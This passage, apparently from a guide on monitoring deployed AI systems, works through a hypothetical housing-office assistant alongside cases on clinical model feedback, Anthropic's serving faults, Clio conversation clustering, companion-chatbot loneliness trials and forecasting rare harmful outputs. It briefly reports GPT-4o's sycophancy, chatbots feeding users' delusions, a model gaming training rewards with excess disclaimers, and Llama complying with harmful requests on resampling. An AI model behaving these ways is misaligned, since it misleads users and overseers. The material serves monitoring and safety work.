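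Hospitals have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop. The model then appears to overestimate risk when its predictions are compared with the records, so the most useful models may look the least accurate.

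Feedback can also make a bad prediction look good. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer a form of life support to anyone below 10%, so these patients don't get it and die. A model retrained on the new records then predicts a 0% chance. An error count would show excellent performance throughout.

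The housing office can easily avoid this problem by judging each flag on whether the assistant's answer was wrong, regardless of what happened to the tenant afterwards. A doctor has no similar check, because no rule book shows whether a patient would have collapsed without treatment.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or wards to use the model or not, then comparing how patients do. Such trials are the most convincing remedy, but they are expensive, can be unethical, and may take so long that the model is out of date by the end. Another remedy is to build models that predict the outcome under a specified treatment. Ideally, these are built with data from randomised trials. Otherwise, they depend on strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. Hospitals should also record how often clinicians act on the predictions, to help tell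 prevented harms from wrong predictions.

A hospital could also monitor only the patients whom doctors did not treat, since no treatment has changed their outcomes. This can mislead, because doctors tend to treat the patients at highest risk and their trust in the model changes over time. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the approach can still work if the hospital compares patients with the same predicted risk. It also requires either that doctors decide whom to treat using only the prediction and other recorded information, or that the bias from their choices stays constant.

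A constant bias is harmless when the goal is to detect change. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of a complication for a group of patients. Doctors treat those who look sickest, and only 20% of the rest develop the complication. That rate is 10 percentage points too low, but a later rise to 25% would still be a sign that something had changed. If doctors had meanwhile begun to trust the model more and treated different patients, the rise might be due only to that. If doctors treat nearly everyone at high risk, too few untreated patients remain to detect a change quickly.

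Feng and colleagues developed a CUSUM for this setting whose limits adjust as the patients and the model change. They applied it to hospital records and a model that predicts nausea after surgery. When they left the model unchanged, the alarm went off during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model's predicted risks stayed in line with the observed rates when they kept retraining it. The choice of measure also affects how soon a change is detected, and *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) warns that the AUC, a popular measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, is slow to reveal one.

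### The case for statistical monitoring in health care

According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, US and European regulators stress monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should detect declines with formal tests that have known error rates and need few cases with known correct answers. Clinicians now mostly check performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline. Averages can also hide a decline that affects only one group.

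Their proposal has three stages. The hospital first tests whether the patients or the relation between their data and their diagnoses has changed since before deployment. If it finds a significant change, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ. The null hypothesis is

*M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ

where *M*₀ is the performance score before deployment and *M*₁ is the score now. If the test rejects this, the hospital looks for the groups that the decline affects most, and collects new correct answers to recalibrate the model. A separate test can check whether the score has fallen below a fixed minimum.

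One of their tests is especially useful for finding problems that don't show up in a model's average accuracy. The hospital marks each prediction as right or wrong, then tests whether the combination of patients' characteristics and these marks has changed. The test can detect when a model gets better for young patients and worse for old ones, even if its average accuracy stays the same.

To reduce the need for correct answers, Dolin and colleagues suggest substitutes that arrive sooner, such as laboratory results, billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. These substitutes can also become less reliable over time. They also suggest asking clinicians to label the most informative cases, often those where the model is least certain. A hospital that does this can't report the error rate among the labelled cases as the model's overall error rate, because it chose the difficult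 ones.

A formal test, like a fixed limit for release, lets outsiders check the result and makes a bad result hard to dismiss. Dolin and colleagues also compare their approach with models that keep learning while in use. Such models can adapt quickly, but they need a steady supply of correct answers, and an auditor would struggle to tell which version was used for which patient.

The order of the stages is less convincing. The first test will find changes that don't matter if there are many patients, and may miss an important one if there are few. A hospital that already has correct answers should test performance directly, whether or not the patients seem to have changed. Most of the tests the paper lists also compare two fixed samples, so running them every week would bring back the problem of repeated looks. The paper mentions sequential methods as a remedy but doesn't explain them in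 detail.

It is also a position paper with no applied results, and it leaves out generative models, so it doesn't cover systems like the housing office's assistant. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing monitoring when few correct answers are available, although they used benchmark questions and images, not patients. Hospitals are starting to build the necessary records. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that logs every input and output, the model's version and how the clinician responded, which lets hospitals monitor input drift continuously.

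### Three faults at Anthropic

Besides drift, a model's performance can decline because a supplier introduces a fault when changing the software that runs it. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three such faults, which made some of Claude's answers worse without any change to the model itself.

| Fault | Start | Affected models | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
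| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| A wrong setting sometimes produced very unlikely words, such as Thai in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler error sometimes removed the most likely next word | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4–12 September |

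The first fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, which took longer to reach some other companies' cloud platforms. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late August. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made the first fault much worse. Complaints rose sharply that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

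A single complaint that a model has got worse is weak evidence. Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be wrong, but in this case they were right.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still finish a test task. The company also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, which made them look like random variation.

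Averages would also have hidden the first fault at the start. If 5% of answers are normally bad, half of those from the wrong servers are bad, and 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the overall rate rises only to about 5.4%. By the formula used for the release test, Anthropic would need to check about 59,000 answers from before the change and another 59,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise. If it compared misrouted requests with the others, it would need only about a dozen answers from each group. Averages also hide how unevenly the harm is spread among users. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

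Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating complaints. The continuous checks address the most obvious gap, because testing a correctly configured server can't detect requests going to the wrong server.

#### Later cases

Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the causes were in the product built around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default, and reversed this on 7 April after complaints. A change on 26 March was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic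 added an instruction to keep answers short. This made Claude worse at programming, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated internal changes had made the deletion bug harder to find, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to these instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the same version as customers.

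On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into a possible problem with three of the interfaces developers use. The first notice did not give the cause or the share of requests affected. An organisation that had built its assistant on the model could not have learned from this notice whether its users were getting worse answers.

The housing office can partly protect itself by asking the assistant the same 200 questions every day and checking the answers against the benefit rules. This would quickly reveal a fault that spoils a tenth of the answers. It would probably miss one like Anthropic's first fault in early August, which sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong server, because that rate would affect fewer than two of the 200 questions a day on average.

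## Finding outcomes nobody anticipated

Each alarm in the monitoring plan tracks a number chosen in advance, so staff can't set one for an effect they haven't thought of. Asking the assistant the same 200 questions every day has a similar limit, because staff also chose those in advance. To find unexpected effects, the office needs methods that don't start from its list of harms. It can read random conversations, use software to sort conversations into groups, collect reports from tenants, and study what happens to tenants beyond what the logs record.

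### Reading random conversations

Suppose a tenant asks the assistant in Polish whether she qualifies for the rent allowance. The assistant correctly says she does, but translates "allowance" with a word that usually means "loan", and she replies that she would rather not go into debt. The office's checkers would mark the assistant's answer as correct because they compare replies with the benefit rules. Someone who read the whole conversation and asked what the tenant will do next would see that she isn't going to apply.

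The office can read conversations with that question in mind. It draws them at random and removes the names. A caseworker and a tenants' representative each write down what the tenant wanted, what she will probably do now, and anything that seems strange. They compare their notes with the list of harms only afterwards, because readers who start from the list tend to see what is on it. When they find something not on the list, they search the logs for similar cases.

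Reading random conversations works well for finding common outcomes but badly for rare ones. By the rule of thumb for trials without failures, staff would have to read about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in one of 10,000. That would take 75 weeks at 400 conversations a week, and more than 11 years at the 50 a week in the office's plan. For an outcome that occurs in one of 100 conversations, staff would need to read only about 300, which would take six weeks at 50 a week.

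The number of tenants affected before staff read a case depends only on the share of conversations they read. If each of the 10,000 weekly questions is a separate conversation, staff who read 400 a week read 4%. At that share, about 75 tenants (3 divided by 0.04) will have experienced the outcome by the time the office has a 95% chance of having read at least one case. That takes less than a week for a common outcome and a year and a half for a rare one. If staff read 50 conversations a week, the number rises to 600 tenants. Both numbers double if staff recognise only half of the cases they read.

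The office is more likely to find rare problems if it takes part of the sample from conversations where they seem more likely, such as long ones, those with repeated questions and those in less common languages. Suppose 2% of conversations are in Polish and the "loan" mistake happens only in those. One case in 10,000 conversations overall is then one in 200 Polish conversations, so reading 600 of them is enough to make finding a case likely, and the office receives that many in three weeks. The rest of the sample should stay random, because nobody knows in advance where all the unexpected outcomes will occur.

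More reading can't make up for what the logs leave out, such as why a tenant never started a conversation.

### Grouping conversations by machine

Some problems become visible only across many conversations. A tenant might report broken heating to the assistant, which can't pass the fault on, and that exchange may look harmless on its own. But if 90 tenants a week do this, they are using the assistant as a repairs line, and the office isn't receiving their reports.

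Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns of this kind in conversations with Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups answers with similar meanings.
3. Claude reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
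4. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or users, and Claude removes any whose summary still includes private information.
5. An analyst explores the remaining groups on a map, starting from broad topics, and can colour them by features such as language or growth.

Clio found a group of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they led investigators to a spam network of automated accounts, which Anthropic banned. The company also used Clio when it expected outcomes it couldn't predict, such as after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024 and before that year's US elections. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

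In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can sort conversations, but finding topics that researchers planted is easier than noticing a problem nobody anticipated. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, so the housing office could group three months of questions for about $63.

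Grouping is poor at finding rare events because it needs many similar conversations. Suppose the office drops groups of fewer than 50 to protect tenants' privacy. The 90 weekly reports of broken heating would reach that size within days. An outcome that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would produce 13 cases in three months and take 50 weeks to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues also note that Clio analyses only conversations, not their effects in the world, and that its results can't prove a behaviour is absent.

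#### The 2026 studies

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit AI evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams received only the grouped results.

The Stanford team's main finding was that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. They did so most often when they wanted professional guidance on matters such as law or money. Earlier research had suggested that people keep such work for themselves, so the finding could change a developer's list of harms. The Oxford team found early signs that users push back when Claude refuses or disagrees. METR's first results suggest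 that newer models save programmers more time. All three teams relied on Claude's judgement of the conversations, so their findings are more useful for deciding what to investigate next than as measurements.

#### False patterns

The tool can also produce patterns that don't exist. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking for each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is done sitting down. The group descriptions also tend to be too negative, for example describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford team because it suspected a badly worded question had made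 them misleading.

Even with well-worded questions, two runs on the same data sort the conversations into different groups, and about a tenth of conversations cover several topics but go into only one group. Anthropic therefore recommends giving Claude a "nothing notable" option, using the groups for ideas, and counting with a separate classifier that has fixed categories.

These precautions help only if somebody can check a suspicious group. The outside researchers could not read the Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. At the housing office, by contrast, an authorised caseworker can open 20 of the conversations behind a suspicious group and see within two hours whether the pattern is real.

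### Reports from users and the people around them

Tenants may know about outcomes that no log records. Suppose the assistant tells people who have moved to submit a new application with their new address. This updates the address but also sends them to the back of the waiting list for a flat. They find out months later, and some complain.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting reports from people affected by a particular AI system about their experiences with it. Whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time to find out how the system behaves. Certain results lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version. Relatives can report as well as users, which matters when a user can't see the problem. If a chatbot has spent two weeks telling a man that he is a "chosen one", his partner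 is more likely to report it than he is.

Organisations often fail to combine the reports they receive. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the database. US health agencies, by contrast, monitor reports of side effects after vaccination for any that occur unusually often. Doctors noticed early that some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine, but only later analysis of the reports showed that the higher risk seemed limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that grouping the reports by age and sex from the start could have confirmed this sooner.

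Social media has incidentally revealed some unexpected outcomes of AI systems. Dai and colleagues think that likes and reposts helped show OpenAI how many people had noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose long conversations with ChatGPT had fed spiritual delusions, but those accounts did not prompt a comparable response. One reason may be that the delusions were harder to fix. A flattering answer to a silly question is also easier to share as a funny screenshot than a slow mental breakdown is. A waiting list in one city would attract even less attention, so the office needs its own reporting form, ideally next to every answer.

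Who runs the scheme affects what it can achieve. A developer can change the system but may ignore bad news, which an outside group can publish. However, the outside group can't see how many people use the system and may run out of money. The housing office is in between, like a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing up appointments. The hospital system can change its own guidance and press the supplier for a fix. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for an AI system that is in mainstream use and meets their full definition, so the case for such schemes rests mostly on evidence from other fields.

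#### Comparing complaint rates

Drug-safety researchers, like the housing office, don't know how many people had reason to complain, so they compare the mix of reports about one drug with the mix for other drugs.

Suppose that 12 of 200 complaints from tenants who used the assistant concern a lost place on the waiting list, compared with 30 of 3,000 complaints from other tenants. The ratio is

(12 / 200) / (30 / 3,000) = 6% / 1% = 6

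If both groups complained about the same things, the office would expect two such complaints from the assistant's users, not 12. With numbers this small, the true ratio could be from about 3 to 11, but even 3 would justify looking at the 12 cases. In them, the office would find the advice about new applications, which its checkers had passed because following it does update the address.

The ratio compares complaints, not tenants, so a ratio of 6 doesn't mean that the assistant makes the problem six times as likely. The ratio can also change while the harm stays the same. If a newspaper article about wrong deadlines brings in another 200 complaints about the assistant, the same 12 cases become 12 of 400 and the ratio falls to 3. An article about waiting lists could raise it. Single cases give absurdly high ratios, since 1 of 200 against 1 of 3,000 is a ratio of 15. Drug-safety teams therefore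 usually want at least three cases and a ratio of at least 2 before they investigate further.

The calculation also needs a category for each subject. If the complaints team files all 12 under "applications, other", nobody will compute the ratio. Someone first has to read the free text, or have software group it, and add categories for new subjects.

The ratio still leaves out people who don't know that anything went wrong, and groups differ in how readily they report problems. Competitors or pranksters can also submit false reports, but this is manageable as long as a high ratio leads only to an investigation by staff.

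### Effects that leave no trace in the logs

When tenants visited a branch about a form, they sometimes mentioned that they were behind with the rent, and the clerk would offer them a payment plan. Now they get the form from the assistant and never have that conversation. A few more families face eviction as a result, even though every reply is correct and nobody complains.

Interviews are the cheapest way to discover effects nobody anticipated. The interviewer should start with the tenant's life, such as what she did the last time she had trouble with her housing, and mention the assistant only later. The office should also interview people who have stopped visiting or phoning, and find some of them through advice centres, because its own logs cover only users. Twenty interviews have an 88% chance of including an affected tenant if one in ten is affected, but only an 18% chance if one in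 100 is. A field study, in which a researcher spends several days watching people in a branch and an advice centre, can reveal habits that tenants wouldn't think to mention.

Interviews can show that an effect is possible, but not how common it is or whether it does more harm than good. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, one man said his companion had helped him manage stress, which led him to stop his medication and therapy. Another participant said hers had made her more reliable about taking medication. Developers should watch for users who give up treatment, but two accounts can't show which effect is more common.

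#### The OpenAI–MIT trial

Researchers need a comparison to measure such effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

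People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But participants chose how much to use it, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. On average, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused these changes.

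Assigning people to text or voice by lottery makes the comparison between the two stronger. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, though these advantages faded with heavy use. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day instead of 4.4, so comparing people at the same amount of use leaves out any harm the voices cause by keeping people talking.

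A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), combined the trial with data from the ChatGPT platform. Most sampled users had fairly neutral or practical conversations, but a small group of heavy users often showed emotional attachment. An average over all users would barely reflect this group. Researchers could find it in the platform data and use the trial's surveys to connect heavy use with how people felt.

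#### Taking AI away

Experiments that introduce people to AI can show its effects only on new users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied established users by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned one group to stop for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites.

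The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people in person, and their working hours did not change significantly. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI.

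A developer could not have found this effect by reading conversations. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, and only 3% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. A developer who reads a request for a soup recipe, for example, can't tell that the user would otherwise have phoned her mother for it.

The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The effect is small, and the statistical evidence is only moderate (*p* = 0.03). The participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. A fifth of them dropped out (14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group). If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the study would exaggerate the benefit of stopping for two weeks. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they corrected for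 dropouts, but such corrections can use only what the researchers know about the people who left. Only 81% of those who finished in the two-week group fully complied, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller. The study also found no significant change in mood or overall well-being.

Longer studies lose even more people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them about a year later. It concluded that sustained AI companionship predicted less human contact and, through that, lower well-being. The analysis corrected for the missing 63%, but because use wasn't randomly assigned, unhappiness may also have kept people using the service.

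AI can reduce loneliness too. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, students who used an AI well-being tool became less lonely over a semester. The control group also became less lonely, but more slowly, so without it the researchers would have credited the tool with the whole improvement. The contrast with ChatGPT suggests the effect depends on what a system encourages people to do, so a developer can't assume a result for one product holds for another.

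A trial is less open-ended than an interview because someone has to choose the survey questions. Zhao and colleagues found more social contact because they asked about it. The housing office could use interviews to learn about the missing conversations with clerks. It could then choose branches by lottery to phone tenants who have used the assistant and ask how they are managing. Comparing rent arrears at those branches with arrears at the others would show whether the calls help.

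### After the first case

Any of these methods may turn up a single odd case, such as the allowance that became a loan. The office can then name that kind of outcome and search for more cases automatically.

#### Why people must check automatic flags

Suppose the mistake occurs in one in 10,000 conversations. The office builds a detector that catches 90% of cases (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of the other conversations (its specificity). Here is what happens in a million conversations, about two years of traffic.

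| | Mistake present | Mistake absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9%) are correct. If the office automatically wrote to every flagged tenant to say that the assistant had misled her, more than 99% of the letters would be wrong. Even at a specificity of 99.99%, only about half of the flags would be correct.

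The detector is still useful to a caseworker who reads the flagged conversations. About one in 112 of them would be a real case, compared with one in 10,000 random conversations. Reading 100 flagged conversations a week is manageable.

Anthropic's own classifiers have raised such false alarms. They flagged people who wanted help with a CV, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed how much damage a sword does. They also often missed sexually explicit content when the user asked for a translation. Tamkin and colleagues found these errors by having Claude rate how worrying each conversation was and looking for groups where the ratings and the flags disagreed. This method would miss errors that Claude and the classifiers share. Anthropic does not act against accounts on the basis of Clio's groups alone, and authorised staff review suspicious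 conversations first.

#### Forecasting how often it will happen

The office may also want to know how bad a newly found behaviour could become as more people use the assistant, but sampling a few thousand conversations gives little information about very rare behaviour. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation has the same limit.

Unexpected outcomes are hard to find partly because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once. When asked each one up to 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. A question that got an acceptable answer in testing may therefore still have a small chance of getting a bad one. If each of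 the office's questions had a one in 100,000 chance of a disastrous answer, the chance of at least one such answer would be about 10% in a week and over 99% in a year.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned these small chances into a forecasting method. They estimate, for each test question, the probability *p* that an answer shows the behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability. Most of the risk often comes from the few questions with the highest values, and those values grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. If *p*(*n*) is the level that only one question in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

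ln(1/*n*) ≈ *a* × *s*(*n*) + *b*, where *s*(*n*) = −ln(−ln *p*(*n*))

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten riskiest test questions and extend the line to larger values of *n*. As a simplified example, suppose one question in 100 reaches a *p* of 0.1% and one in 1,000 reaches 1%. Each tenfold increase in *n* then reduces −ln *p* by a third.

| Number of questions | Chance that the riskiest question gets the bad answer |
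|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 (one week) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (ten weeks) | 13% |

The office could test 1,000 questions, find none that usually goes wrong, and still expect that within ten weeks someone will ask a question that goes wrong about one time in eight.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough for a developer to judge whether to worry, but not to show that an assistant meets a 1% limit. Across their tests of the riskiest single question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also suggest running it during deployment, as a warning of how close a model is to producing some unwanted behaviour.

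The method has two serious limits. It assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions, so it would not predict what happens when new benefit rates start in January. The researchers also checked it only up to deployments 1,000 times the size of the test, and a large chatbot may need forecasts well beyond that. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a narrow set of test questions is risky.

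Measuring small probabilities takes a lot of computing, because collecting 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 questions means generating a million answers. Angell and colleagues reduce this by sampling from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration. They can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, but the method requires access to the inside of the model, which the housing office doesn't have.

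*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find rare events in stages, using only the model's answers. For example, a search could find the prompts that lead to the longest 10% of answers, search similar prompts for the longest 10% of those, and repeat. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues tried the method on 12 models to find answers that run on far too long. They warn that, because software generated the prompts, the results compare models under fixed conditions and don't estimate how often anything happens in real use.

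All of these forecasts need the behaviour to be defined first. They can show how often the assistant will call an allowance a loan, but only after somebody has noticed it doing so.

### Privacy and cost

Looking for anything unusual requires examining all use of a system, which is more intrusive than checking whether a deadline is right. Tamkin and colleagues argue that grouping conversations lets analysts learn from millions of them without reading them, and in their audit of 5,000 conversations, no group description contained private information. This protection is weakest in safety investigations, where rare harms matter most, because Anthropic keeps even small groups and can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff have access.

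Outsiders disagree about how well the grouped results protect people. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the released data, and they could not. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, extracted private medical facts about invented patients from a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack on its real system far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't properly test for this attack, and that only formal mathematical guarantees would be enough. The housing office can avoid much of this risk by not publishing its groups. It should also tell tenants that staff read a sample of conversations, and let them choose whether to take part in interviews.

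The time and money needed are a stronger objection for a small organisation. Reading 30,000 conversations at six minutes each takes 3,000 hours. The computing needed to group conversations costs little, but Anthropic's teams spend weeks refining their questions, and Anthropic found the outside studies slow and expensive to support. Payments to participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial came to as much as about $40,000, not counting salaries. A housing office could not realistically spend that much, though it is a small sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

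The office can manage a weekly review of 50 conversations, a complaint form that somebody reads, and 20 interviews every six months. To find rarer effects, it needs to work with other cities. If ten cities of the same size used the same assistant and grouped their conversations together, an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would reach the minimum group size of 50 in five weeks instead of 50 weeks.

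## Responding to an unexpected outcome and checking the fix

By comparing complaints, the housing office found 12 tenants who had lost their place on the waiting list for a flat. All of them had moved house, and the assistant had told them to submit a new application. Nobody had foreseen this harm, so the register contains no instructions for it. The office needs a general procedure, written in advance, for responding to unforeseen harms, which NIST also recommends in MANAGE 2.3 of its framework.

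| Step | In the housing office | When |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Staff ask the assistant about a change of address in 20 wordings and look up some of the tenants' files | Same day |
| Limit the damage | Questions about moving go to caseworkers | Same day |
| Search old records | An analyst looks for every tenant with two applications | Within a week |
| Inform | The office writes to those tenants and restores their places | Within two weeks |
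| Find the cause | Developers trace the advice to an ambiguous page on the city's website | Within two weeks |
| Fix | The web editor rewrites the page, and the developers add a rule to the assistant's instructions | Within three weeks |
| Retest | Checkers put new questions about moving to the assistant | Before it answers tenants on the subject again |
| Add to the list | The harm gets a register entry with a measure, a pass mark and an owner | When the fix goes live |

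The office limits the damage before it knows the cause, because tenants keep losing their places while the developers investigate. But staff should first save the conversations, the assistant's instructions and the model's version number. If they change the instructions before saving them, they may never be able to reproduce the fault.

The office deletes most conversations after 30 days, so it can't rely on the logs for the search, but the waiting-list database still holds both applications. Suppose it shows that 170 tenants applied twice in the 40 weeks since the assistant's launch, compared with 50 in the same weeks a year earlier. The assistant then probably caused about 120 cases, ten times the number of complaints. The office can't tell which 120, but it can give all 170 tenants their old places back.

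The letter should tell each tenant that the office has already restored her place on the list and that she doesn't have to prove what the assistant told her. Restoring places won't undo all the damage. If four of the 170 would have had a flat by now, they have still waited months longer than they should have, so the office might offer them the next suitable flats.

### Choosing how to limit the damage

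| Measure | In the housing office | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A caseworker keeps the tenant's original application date | Helps only tenants the office knows about |
| Restrict | Caseworkers answer all questions about moving | The software may not recognise every such question |
| Roll back | The office returns to last month's version | The old version may give the same advice |
| Switch off | The page shows only the telephone number and the forms | Tenants lose the whole service |

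Switching the software off is the surest way to stop bad answers, but the office then needs another way to handle the questions. If 6,000 of the 10,000 weekly questions became five-minute telephone calls, they would take 500 hours, or about 17 people working 30 hours a week. An office without those people would leave tenants with urgent questions on hold. For the waiting-list problem, a restriction is enough if a quick test shows that the software recognises questions about moving.

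#### Why rollback needs a rehearsal

Rehearsing a rollback can reveal problems that aren't obvious from the written plan. In a rehearsal, the duty officer's deputy restores last month's version on a copy of the system, without help from the developers, while a colleague times her. She may find that the supplier has withdrawn the old model or that the old version can't read the current benefits database. If the system makes 200 harmful errors a week, a rollback that takes two days instead of ten minutes allows about 57 more.

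The rehearsal should also test whether the restored version causes the same harm. After OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, the restored version had a similar problem with flattery.

Sometimes rollback is impossible or can't undo the harm. A supplier can't recall a model that users have downloaded, and going back to an earlier version of the assistant won't restore a lost right to appeal. In other cases the old version is worse. If the city has extended the appeal period from 14 to 21 days since last month, the old version will discourage tenants who still have a week to appeal.

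A rollback also doesn't remove the cause of the problem. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its training rewards, for example by adding too many disclaimers to score well for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company resumed from an earlier copy and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn the same habits. This rollback was comparatively easy because Anthropic had kept the earlier copy and nobody outside the company depended on the newer one.

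### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Drivers in Texas and other states must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop sign extended. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October.

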